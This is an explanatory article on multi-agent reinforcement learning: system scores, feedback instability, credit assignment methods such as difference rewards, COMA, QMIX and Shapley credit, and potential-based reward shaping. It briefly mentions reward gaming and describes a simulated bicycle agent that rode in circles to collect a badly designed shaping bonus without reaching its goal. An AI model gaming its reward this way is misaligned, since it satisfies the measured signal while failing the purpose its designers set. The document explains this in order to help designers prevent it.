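# Tuning agents from system-wide feedback: rewards, control loops and instability in multi-agent systems

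## What is being adjusted, and from what signal?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, whose actions in a shared environment affect each other's results. An agent can be a program, a robot, a network router or a person. Often the goal is defined for the whole group. For example, a communication network should deliver its traffic quickly, and a fleet of warehouse robots should clear the day's orders. The system's designer, the person or program that sets the agents' incentives, can measure how well the whole system performs and use that measurement to change how each agent behaves.

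Most of the methods need the measurement to be a single number, the system score G, which someone has to choose and can choose badly. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call it "world utility" and point out that it need not exist inside the system. A national economy, for example, has no built-in score, but an analyst can judge it by one chosen from outside, such as average gross domestic product.

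An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action, given what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward, without being shown the right action. The local reward is the number that one agent learns from or earns. It may equal G, cover only part of it, or measure something else.

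### The loop

The arrangement runs in a cycle:

1. Each agent observes what it can and acts on its current policy.
2. The actions together produce an outcome, which the designer measures as G.
3. The designer, or a rule that the designer wrote in advance, turns the measurement into a signal for each agent: a reward, a price, a written comment.
4. Each agent changes its policy in response.
5. The agents act again, and the new outcome gives a new measurement.

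Control engineers would call this a closed loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a textbook on feedback, defines feedback as interaction between systems that influence each other. Here the agents determine the score, which in turn changes them.

Step 4 causes much of the difficulty. All the agents change at once, so each one is learning about an environment made up largely of other learners. An action that earned a high reward yesterday can earn a low one today only because the other agents now act differently.

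A large system has too many possible joint actions for one learner to control everything, though that would be simpler. A hundred agents with two options each have about 10³⁰ joint actions, while each agent alone has two. Splitting the problem among several learners makes the learning feasible, but someone must then decide what objective to give each learner.

### Two servers

Suppose that 100 agents each have one job per round and send it to one of two identical servers. Write n1 and n2 for the loads, that is, the number of jobs on each server, so that n1 + n2 = 100. The system score is

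G = −(n1² + n2²)

If every job waits for a time equal to the load on its server, then n1 jobs wait n1 units each and n2 jobs wait n2 units each, for a total of n1² + n2². G is this total with a minus sign, so that higher is better. An even split gives the best possible score, −5,000. A 60/40 split gives −5,200, and putting all 100 jobs on one server gives −10,000. If every agent tosses a coin, G averages −5,050, so in this example the agents can do quite well without feedback, and bad feedback can make them do far worse.

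If each agent receives a local reward equal to minus the load on its own server, an agent on the busy server at 60/40 receives −60. If it alone moves to the other server, it receives −41 and G rises from −5,200 to −5,162, so both the agent and the system gain. At 50/50, an agent that moved would go from −50 to −51, so no agent has a reason to move. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The example has about 10²⁹ such equilibria, one for each way of choosing which 50 agents use server 1. All are equally good, but the agents still have to reach one of them.

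An equilibrium can also be terrible for the system as a whole. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, simulated 168 agents who each picked one night of the week to visit a bar. Total enjoyment on a night peaked at six visitors and fell as more came. In one version, only one night of the week offered any enjoyment. The reward rule that the paper treats as natural but naive splits a night's enjoyment equally among its visitors. Under that rule, even a tiny share of the good night is better than the zero reward on any other night, so it is a Nash equilibrium for all 168 agents to attend that night. By the paper's formula, total enjoyment is then less than a billionth, compared with about 15 when six agents attend.

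In the simulations, this rule performed worst of the three tested. Giving every agent the whole week's total as its reward worked better, and a difference reward, which is roughly the agent's own contribution to that total, worked best. The ranking was the same when all seven nights counted equally. The agents used the same learning method throughout, so the differences in performance come from the rewards.

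### What the designer can change

The most direct thing to change is the reward used in training. Artificial agents have no prior desires, so before they start to learn, the designer can replace a reward such as "minus the load on your server" with any other formula. Wolpert et al. contrast this with the position of anti-trust regulators, who have to add penalties on top of the desires that people and firms already have.

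Prices and payments can influence agents already in operation without changing their aims, because the designer changes only what their actions cost. A toll on server 1 worth five units of waiting would leave 47 or 48 agents there instead of 50, which could be useful if that machine tended to overheat. Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed market mechanisms for computer systems in *Markets and Computation*, arguing that prices can combine many local decisions into behaviour that works globally. *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes a later case, in which Huberman and Clearwater had a building's temperature controllers bid against one another to buy or sell warm and cool air, and the auction spread the temperature evenly. The survey is more critical of markets in general. It says they rely on central communication and control, often need a lot of hand-tailoring,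 and had already drawn doubts about how well they perform in practice.

If the agents are neural networks, the designer can also change their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Reinforcement learning changes them gradually, using the reward. The designer can also change them in one step, for instance by retraining all the agents on records of the rounds with the highest G, or by replacing an unsuccessful agent's weights with a copy of a successful one's.

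In a language-model agent, a large language model reads a description of the situation and writes out the next action. The designer can also adjust this kind of agent by changing the text it reads, without changing the model's weights. The designer can rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions) or add a note, such as "server 1 was overloaded last time", to the memory that the agent reads at the start of each round. These changes are quick to make, and people can read them.

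It also carries a risk in the two-server example. If all 100 agents read the same note and draw the same conclusion, they all move to server 2, and G drops to −10,000. Wolpert and Tumer discuss this failure in the original version of the bar problem, where each agent tries to predict whether the bar will be full. If most agents expect a quiet night, most of them go and the bar is crowded, so acting on the shared forecast makes it wrong. The two-server problem is closely related to the version where the bar holds exactly half the agents, which is called the minority game because whoever ends up in the smaller group chose correctly.

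### An inner loop and an outer loop

Two kinds of learning can happen in these systems at once, usually at different speeds. In the inner loop, the agents adjust their policies to their current rewards, while in the outer loop, the designer revises those rewards based on how the whole system is doing. Wolpert and colleagues call the inner loop "microlearning" and the outer loop "macrolearning".

In the server example, the inner loop is each agent learning over many rounds which server has the shorter wait. The outer loop might be an operator who checks G once a week and raises or lowers the toll. If the operator changed the toll every round, the reward would change before the agents had learned it, and the operator would judge each toll before the agents had responded to it.

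Wolpert and colleagues argue for an outer loop because the designer seldom knows in advance how the agents will affect one another, so the initial rewards are usually only a good first guess. In their second set of experiments, some agents copied the actions of others. An action that was good for a leader could then harm the system once its followers repeated it, and a reward calculated as if the leader acted alone would not reflect this harm. Their outer loop regrouped the agents while the system ran, so that agents with strong effects on one another shared a reward. They report optimal performance on the problem, but it was a small one that they had built to have this leader-follower structure.

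### Correction, gain and delay

When agents leave the busier server for the quieter one, they reduce the imbalance that prompted them to move. This is negative feedback, which designers usually want despite its name. Positive feedback enlarges the initial change. If each agent's reward equalled the load on its server, a 51/49 split would draw agents to the server with 51, and the incentive to move would grow with the gap until all 100 were on one server. That state is also a Nash equilibrium, and it has the worst possible G.

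Negative feedback does not guarantee a steady system, because the size and timing of the correction also matter. Gain is the size of the correction relative to the error. Suppose server 1 has 70 of the 100 jobs, 20 more than its half. If 10 agents leave, the gain is one half and the loads move to 60/40. If 20 leave, the gain is one and the split is even. If 40 leave, the gain is two and server 1 is left with 30 jobs. G is then as bad as before, and the agents have the same reason to move back.

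Delay is the time between a change in the system and the agents' response to it. According to Brown University's *Feedback in Instrumentation Systems*, some delay is inevitable in the feedback path of any physical system. Suppose the agents use the cautious gain of one half but see counts that are one round old. Ten agents leave, which makes the split 60/40. The posted count still shows 70, so ten more leave and the split is even. The posted count then shows 60, so another five leave even though the servers are already balanced. This overshoot dies away, but Youssefmir and Huberman's *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* describes a model of agents choosing between two resources that settles at a Nash equilibrium when information is perfect and immediate, and can oscillate, even chaotically, when it arrives late.

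The system may never settle, because each round of corrections creates the error that the next round corrects. Agents may also engage in reward gaming, learning to raise the measured G without achieving what G stands for. Objective drift may also occur, where the local rewards come to favour something other than the system's purpose even though no agent has manipulated the measurement.

### Where the subject came from

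Computer networks first prompted work on this subject. In the late 1980s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) noticed that programs on large networks had begun to compete for printers, servers and processor time without a central scheduler. Huberman (1988), in *The Ecology of Computation*, collected articles that applied ecology, game theory, markets and evolutionary biology to such systems, including Miller and Drexler's proposal. Huberman's short article of the same name, in the magazine *The Scientist*, explains the name. Programs on an open network make local decisions with imperfect and sometimes outdated information, so they can behave much like the members of a biological community.

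The PARC group also proposed a reward mechanism to control chaotic behaviour, described in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1990). Agents use different strategies for reading the delayed information, and the strategies that earn more gain followers at the expense of the rest. In their model this turned chaotic behaviour into a stable state, provided that the population kept enough variety. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) showed that even in a system built for one overall goal, cooperation can break down when a benefit reaches every agent regardless of what it contributed. Limited information can cause this, as can conflicting incentives.

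In 1999 Wolpert and Tumer surveyed the programme at NASA's Ames Research Center under the name "collective intelligence". In their account, research on computational ecologies had mostly tried to predict what a system would do, given its agents and rules. They wanted to solve the inverse problem, working back from the G that somebody wants to be high to the rewards that would make it so. Their account is slightly unfair to PARC, since Hogg and Huberman had also designed a reward mechanism, though they meant it to keep the system steady rather than to maximise G.

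Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for the local rewards. G should be high when all the agents pursue their local rewards, and each agent should have a realistic chance of learning to do well on its own reward. These requirements can conflict. Using G as every agent's reward meets the first, but in a large system the other agents affect G so much that an agent can hardly tell whether its own action helped.

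## How can one agent be rewarded for its share of the system's result?

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. If a designer rewards every agent with the system score G, the agents have to work this out themselves, which takes longer as their number grows.

In the two-server example, suppose that every agent picks server 1 with probability 0.6, so the split averages 60/40 but varies between rounds. An agent that picks server 2 instead of server 1 raises G by about 40 on average, while the choices of the other 99 agents typically shift G by about 200. If the agent tries each server half the time and compares the average scores, the random error in the comparison takes about 100 rounds to shrink to the size of the agent's own effect. With 10,000 agents, it takes about 10,000 rounds. Both estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the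 other agents don't change their behaviour in the meantime.

The load on the agent's own server is a much clearer signal. Picking server 2 cuts that load by about 20 on average, and the other agents typically shift it by only about 5, so a few rounds are enough to detect the effect.

### How learning time grows with the number of agents

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that every method that learns only from a global reward faces a limit of this kind. Their worst case is a very simple problem. Each of n agents has a right action worth 1 and a wrong action worth 0, a trial lasts one step, and the learner sees only the average reward. That average can take only n + 1 different values, so one trial carries little information, while the learner has n right actions to find. To get within 0.05 of the best average reward, it needs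 at least this many trials:

(0.32n − 1.39) / log(n + 1)

Apart from the logarithm, this minimum grows in proportion to the number of agents. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng say that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. That figure leaves out the constant and the logarithm. With them included, the minimum is about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. For 100 agents it is only seven trials, so the bound matters most in very large systems, although a real method can need far more trials than the minimum.

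If the learner can see each agent's own reward, the number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of n. This second result rests on several assumptions:

- The global reward is the average of the local rewards, and each local reward depends only on that agent's own state and action.
- Only a limited number of neighbours directly influence an agent's state, and the learner knows which ones.
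- The agents explore in a way that tries every local situation often enough.

The learner uses the trials to estimate a model of the whole system, then computes a good policy from that model. The number of trials grows only logarithmically, but finding the policy can still require a lot of computation. The two-server system does not meet the assumptions, because each agent's wait depends on what all the others do.

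Bagnell and Ng also simulated 400 independent agents, each with a correct action that produced a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one that produced a reward 20% of the time. A learner that saw the local rewards needed far fewer samples. In another simulation, agents decided which computers in a ring to reboot, and a computer was more likely to fail when a neighbour failed. Agents that learned from their own machine's reward again learned faster, but in this case they had no guarantee of reaching the best policy for the network, because each ignored its machine's effect on its neighbours.

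### Measuring alignment and learnability

*Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005) turned the two requirements for local rewards from section 1 into measurable quantities. The symbol z denotes the state of the whole system, including every agent's actions, and gᵢ(z) is agent i's local reward in that state.

The first quantity is alignment, which they call the degree of factoredness. Take every alternative state z′ that differs from z only in what agent i does. Alignment is the share of these alternatives for which

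[gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0

The product is positive when the local reward and the system score both rise or both fall. An alignment of 1 means that they always move in the same direction.

The second quantity is learnability. For a given alternative state z′, in which anything may differ, it is the ratio

|change in gᵢ when agent i switches to its part of z′ and the others stay| ÷ |change in gᵢ when the others switch to their part of z′ and agent i stays|

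averaged over the alternatives. A high value means that the agent's reward depends mostly on its own behaviour.

Rewarding every agent with G is one extreme of the trade-off between alignment and learnability, with perfect alignment but low learnability in a large system. At the other extreme, the designer could reward each agent with the score it would have received if it were alone in the system. Other agents cannot affect this reward, so its learnability is infinite. But it is useless in the server example, because one job alone on either server gives G = −1, so the agent receives −1 whichever server it chooses.

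### The difference reward

The difference reward is the system score minus the score that the system would have had without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z₋ᵢ is the state with agent i removed. Suppose that agent i changes its action, which takes the system from z to z′. Removing agent i from z′ leaves the same state as removing it from z, because nothing else has changed. The second term is therefore the same before and after, and it cancels:

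Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)] = G(z′) − G(z)

So any change by agent i moves its difference reward and the system score by exactly the same amount.

Suppose an agent is on the busy server when the split is 60/40 and G is −5,200. Without the agent, the split would be 59/40 and the score −5,081, so D = −5,200 + 5,081 = −119. If the agent switches servers, the split becomes 59/41 and G rises to −5,162. The score without the agent is still −5,081, so D rises to −81. The switch therefore raises both D and G by 38.

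An agent on a server with n jobs has D = 1 − 2n, so it needs to know only the load on its own server. Rewarding each agent with D instead of G leaves the average effect of its choice at 40 but cuts the noise from the other agents from about 200 to about 10. The simpler reward of minus the load on the agent's server also works in this example, because D is twice that reward plus one and the two therefore always rank the servers in the same order. In other systems, such a simple reward rarely matches D this well.

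The derivation assumes that the second term, the score without agent i, doesn't depend on i, but this can be false when the process runs over time. If other agents moved out of the way of i's job, deleting the job afterwards doesn't undo their moves, so the second term still depends on what i did. An agent that can influence this term may also be able to raise its reward by lowering the imagined system's score. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with such reactions by resetting everything that the agent's initial state affects, including other agents' later actions, to a fixed value before calculating the second term.

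Perfect alignment also applies only to changes by one agent at a time. If lifting a crate takes two robots, a robot that goes to the crate alone gets a difference reward of zero, the same as if it had stayed idle. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes D++, an earlier method for such tasks that adds imagined copies of the agent and measures how the score changes.

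### Two early NASA experiments

Agogino and Tumer tested the trade-off with 30 simulated rovers that moved around a plane to observe points of interest. The system score counted only the closest rover's observation of each point, so sending several rovers to the same place was wasteful. Each rover steered with a small neural network, and the experimenters added 10% noise to the rovers' movements. The rovers learned from the system score, the difference reward, or a local reward that counted every observation a rover made, even if another rover was closer.

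With the points in fixed positions, rovers on the local reward learned quickly but stopped at a mediocre result, and those on the team score learned slowly but eventually overtook them. The difference reward did better than both. A version of it that took account only of other rovers within one step's travel, an area of less than 3% of the whole, was no longer perfectly aligned but performed best of all because it was easier to learn from.

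When the points moved to new positions in every episode, the team score and the local reward both failed. Rovers on the local reward got worse as they trained because they were learning the wrong behaviour. The full difference reward now performed best, followed by the less demanding version. How much alignment a designer can give up therefore depends on the task. Agogino and Tumer's measures help with that choice because a designer can estimate them from random actions before training. They report that this was 10 to 100 times faster than running the full simulations.

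Subtracting "the score without the agent" is only one option, because the derivation holds for any fixed default action that replaces what the agent did. The earlier experiment by Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults, again using the bar problem. The defaults were staying at home, attending every night, and an average action that spread the agent evenly over the week. The experiment had 60 agents, who chose which nights of the week to attend, and six versions of the problem, in which an agent attended between one and six nights. Wolpert and Tumer averaged the results over 20 runs.

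Using the average action as the default worked well in all six versions. Staying at home worked slightly less well when agents attended many nights. Attending every night worked badly as a default when agents went out only once or twice, but caught up when they went out six times. Rewarding every agent with the team score worked poorly throughout. All four rewards were perfectly aligned, so the differences probably came from learnability. However, agents needed attendance figures for all seven nights to calculate the average-action reward, while the stay-at-home reward in the one-night problem required only the figure for the night the agent attended.

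### Computing what would have happened

The main practical obstacle is calculating the second term, which describes something that did not happen. The designer can calculate it directly only with a formula for G, as in the server example. Otherwise, the designer can rerun a simulator without the agent. This takes a separate run for each agent, so 100 agents need 100 extra runs per round, and the designer must be able to reset the simulator to any moment. This can be practical for teams of language-model agents because, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out, the text produced so far can serve as the full state.

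Random events make reruns harder to interpret. If a fire spreads differently in the two runs, the difference in their results reflects luck as well as the agent's action. Moghaddasi measured this effect in a wildfire simulator. When the two runs used independent random numbers instead of the same ones, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger. Nearly half the values were negative, even though an agent's firefighting could never increase the burning in this simulator.

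Many systems have neither a formula nor a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so most research since 2017 has been on learning the missing term from experience.

### COMA: learning the counterfactual

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced the best-known learned substitute, COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic sees the full state s and the actions a of all the agents, and learns to predict the total future reward, Q(s, a). An agent's credit for its action is

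Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken, πᵢ(b) is the probability that its current policy gives to b, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, which stay the same. The formula compares the result of the action the agent took with the average result if it chose again. Training then makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely.

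Suppose the critic has learned G perfectly in the server example, and the agents are split 60/40. An agent on the busy server tosses a coin to pick a server. G would remain at −5,200 if the agent stayed and rise to −5,162 if it moved, for an average of −5,181. Measured against that average, staying gets a credit of −19 and moving gets +19. The designer does not have to pick a default action, and the agents can act without the critic after training.

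Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit in squads of three to five. They ran each method 35 times. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles in the four scenarios, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% for an otherwise identical version without the counterfactual average. The difference in the first scenario is within the margin of error, but the other three suggest that the counterfactual average helped.

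The critic's predictions have to be accurate for actions that the agent did not take. According to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), the average is reliable only if the agent has tried each alternative often enough in the same state during training. That becomes less likely as training proceeds, because the agent increasingly sticks to the actions it prefers. The critic must also learn about more joint actions as the team grows.

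### Splitting the value: VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition avoids the counterfactual question. Instead of asking what would have happened without an agent, it learns a separate value function for each agent and requires them to combine into the team's value. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used a plain sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

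Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. Training adjusts all the parts together so that their sum predicts the team reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part, which maximises the sum.

Value decomposition is meant to prevent the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do little. Suppose two footballers share a reward for each goal, and one becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots then reduce the team's reward on average, so that player learns not to shoot. In experiments with two-player maze tasks, a single learner controlling both players often left one of them inactive, while value decomposition performed much better.

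A sum is restrictive, and Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, showed that it is stricter than necessary. Agents can choose independently as long as the team value Qtot never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Qtot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX meets this monotonicity condition by combining the agents' values in a network that uses only non-negative weights. The weights can change with the state of the system, so an agent's value can count for more in some situations than in others. In StarCraft II tasks, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX learned faster and reached better results than both VDN, which simply adds up the agents' values, and agents that learned independently.

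Neither method can represent a situation, such as the server example, in which an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. With two agents, G is −4 if they choose the same server and −2 if they choose different ones. If both choose at random while the system learns, the best-fitting sum is −3 for every combination, which gives neither agent a reason to prefer either server. A monotonic mixture cannot fit the scores either, because server 1 would have to be better for the first agent when the second is on server 2 and worse when the second is on server 1. The agents might still settle on different servers by chance, and the learned values would then support those choices. The same restriction is a concern for language-model agents, since the effect of a message depends heavily on its context, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent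 Collaboration* (2026) argues.

### Shapley credit

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the whole score among the agents. Agent i's Shapley value is the average change in the score when agent i joins the system, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) extends the idea to tasks that unfold over time and lists properties that make the division fair. For example, the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute nothing receive nothing, and agents that contribute equally receive equal amounts.

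In the server example, an agent that joins a server with k jobs already on it changes G by −(2k + 1). For an agent on the server with 60 jobs, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 59, so the average change is −60. An agent's Shapley credit is therefore minus the load on its own server, which is the reward that section 1 began with. With loads of 60 and 40, these credits add up to −5,200, which is G. The difference rewards add up to −10,300, so they do not divide the score in this sense.

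Dividing the system's result fairly can still give agents poor incentives. In the bar problem, Shapley credit splits each night's enjoyment equally among that night's visitors, because they all contribute equally and the shares must add up to the total. This equal-split rule performed worst in section 1's simulations. It rewards an agent for joining an overcrowded night because the Shapley value averages the agent's contribution over groups of different sizes, including smaller ones where one more visitor would have increased enjoyment. The difference reward measures only the agent's effect on the group that actually attended.

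Computing exact Shapley credit also takes a great deal of computation, because an agent in a group of 100 could join about 6 × 10²⁹ different subsets of the others. Learning the values of many such subsets has made training unstable, according to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). For language-model agents, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) treats exact credit as intractable and approximates it by removing one agent from the finished run. This is essentially a difference reward.

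### Dr.Reinforce: learning the reward instead of the value

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argued that COMA learns the wrong function. COMA's critic has to predict all future reward, and its training targets are partly its own earlier predictions, which keep changing. Predicting the reward of the current step is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates difference rewards directly from the reward function when the designer knows it. When the designer doesn't, a version called Dr.ReinforceR learns a network R̂ that predicts the reward, and uses

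ΔRᵢ = r − Σ_b πᵢ(b) R̂(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))

where r is the reward that the team actually received. The agent then learns from the sum of these differences over the rest of the episode. The formula has the same shape as COMA's, with immediate reward in place of predicted future reward.

Castellini and colleagues compared the methods on a 10 × 10 grid, with 10 runs per method and teams of increasing size, up to at least eight agents. In the first task, agents had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. With three agents, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both did well. In larger teams, both fell short of the best result, but Dr.ReinforceR still did better than COMA. In the second task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR did nearly as well as the version with the exact reward function, while COMA with five or eight agents did worse than agents that learned independently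 from the shared reward.

Dr.Reinforce learned good policies in every case when it had the exact reward function, which suggests that the difficulty in the larger teams lay in estimating the counterfactual. Prediction errors in the landmark task support this. As the team grew, the reward network became less accurate on unfamiliar combinations of actions, and COMA's critic had larger errors still. The comparison is limited because the tasks were small, and the experimenters chose each method's learning rates with three agents and kept them for larger teams, which may have favored some methods. Difference rewards can also be combined with other techniques. Castellini and colleagues mention work that added shaping, an extra reward that guides agents, to speed up learning.

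### Testing the credit itself

All these experiments test a credit method by measuring how well the agents perform after training. Moghaddasi also checked whether the credit was correct. His wildfire simulator can return to any moment of a fire and replay it with a different action under the same random events. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid. The score is the average burning time across the map, so lower is better. He trained the agents with the same learning algorithm on four kinds of feedback, using eight random seeds for each, and tested them on 30 new fires.

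Agents that shared the team reward scored 26.6%, where lower is better. Agents given a local reward for treating ground on or next to burning cells scored 24.7%, and those given an exact difference reward, calculated by replay, scored 20.9%. The difference reward beat both alternatives in all eight pairs of runs. It kept its lead when the rules on water were more realistic and crews could start firebreaks from burned ground. Agents that learned from a COMA-style critic scored 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward.

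The critics were trained to predict the team's future reward, and the four he examined did this well, explaining more than 90% of its variation. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the replays supported. Future reward depends mostly on how the fire is going, which is the same whichever action one agent picks, so a critic can predict it well and still be badly wrong about the small differences between actions. In many of the cases he checked, all 20 possible actions led to the same result in every replay, and the critic still gave some of them more credit than others.

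The size of the error alone may not explain the poor results, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. It is unclear whether the critics ranked the actions correctly. For one critic, the results were too noisy to tell even after 256 replays of each action. But there is reason to doubt the rankings, because each critic ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and untrained critics did the same.

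This is a single preprint that used one simulator and an adaptation of COMA as the critic, so it does not overturn the StarCraft results. Half of the agents' policies trained on learned credit also got stuck at extreme settings. Moghaddasi retrained them without the limit that caused this, and they still did worse than with the shared reward. The exact difference reward was also handicapped because it counted only the burning that an action prevented in the same step. A crew that cleared a firebreak earned nothing for the spread it blocked later.

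## When does an extra reward leave the goal unchanged?

A crew that clears a firebreak may wait a long time to see the benefit, and many tasks give no reward until they are finished. Such rewards are called sparse. An agent that explores at random may rarely reach one, and when it does, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions helped. The same problem arises in training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward as zero at every intermediate step, followed by one score for the finished output.

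Reward shaping gives the agent an extra reward, F, for signs of progress, so the agent learns from r + F, where r is the original reward. A well-chosen F can speed up learning considerably. But the agent is now maximising a different total, so its best behaviour may also have changed.

### A bonus worth collecting twice

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it received a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and no penalty on the way back.

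In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with four positions in a row, followed by a goal. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the step from position 4 into the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step to the right between positions. Stepping right and then back gives −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so the agent can keep collecting reward forever without reaching the goal.

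The slides repair the hint by giving each state a number, called its potential: 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, and 9 for the goal. The extra reward is the change in potential, so a step to the right still earns 3 but a step back now costs 3. The totals for three routes are:

| Route | Original reward | With 3 per step right | With change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
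| One trip to position 2 and back first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 such trips first | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the simple bonus, the most wasteful route has the highest total reward. Using the change in potential as the bonus adds 9 to every route's total, so their ranking stays the same.

### Why the hint cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form:

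F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The designer can choose any function of the state as the potential Φ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. It must be the same γ that the agent uses in learning. In the example above, γ is 1.

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its three hints, discounted to the start, are:

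- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent cannot influence it. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, which doesn't change which policies are optimal or nearly optimal.

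Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment. Any other extra reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. It may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to show that separately.

The guarantee holds even for a useless potential, but a good one helps the agent learn faster. The ideal potential for each state is the total reward the agent could still earn from it, so designers try to approximate that, for example from the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are. The agent can therefore correct for a misleading potential through experience, as it would correct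 poor initial estimates.

### What to do when an episode ends

Most training happens in episodes that stop after a finite number of steps, which leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T). The agent can influence this term by choosing where to finish. In Klassen's example, if a time limit stopped the agent at position 4, it would keep 9 points from hints without reaching the goal.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each potential in the next transition, so a potential left at the end of an episode is never subtracted. With a zero potential at the goal, the last step in the example subtracts 9 and the three totals return to 97, 95 and −103. The original value of 9 was harmless only because all the routes ended at the same goal and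 γ was 1. With a lower γ, the same final potential would be worth more to an agent that finished sooner.

This remedy has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. If the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same total reward, however close they came. The hint can still help an agent that learns from individual steps, but it gives no information to one that compares only whole-episode totals. The paper's method leaves the final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning.

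### Many agents: the same equilibria, a different result

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the theorem to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the total reward of each of agent i's policies by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀), through the same cancellation. Shaping therefore doesn't change whether an agent could gain by switching policies, so the Nash equilibria stay the same whether one agent or all of them receive shaping rewards.

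However, most multi-agent systems have several equilibria, and hints change what the agents try while they are learning. A bad hint only slows learning for a single agent that explores enough, but it can leave a group permanently in a worse equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. If it takes the risk, each agent picks action a or b, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. The game's equilibria result in either the safe 9 or the matched 10. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by playing safe. They ran each version of the experiment 100 times for 100,000 episodes.

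Without hints, the agents reached the best result 72% of the time, compared with 100% when they had a potential that favoured matching. With a potential of 15 on the mismatch state, they never reached it and settled on the safe option instead. One likely reason is that the hint made them try mismatched actions early, so the first agent learned that the risky option gave poor rewards. These agents settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without hints, so fast convergence does not show that a hint is good.

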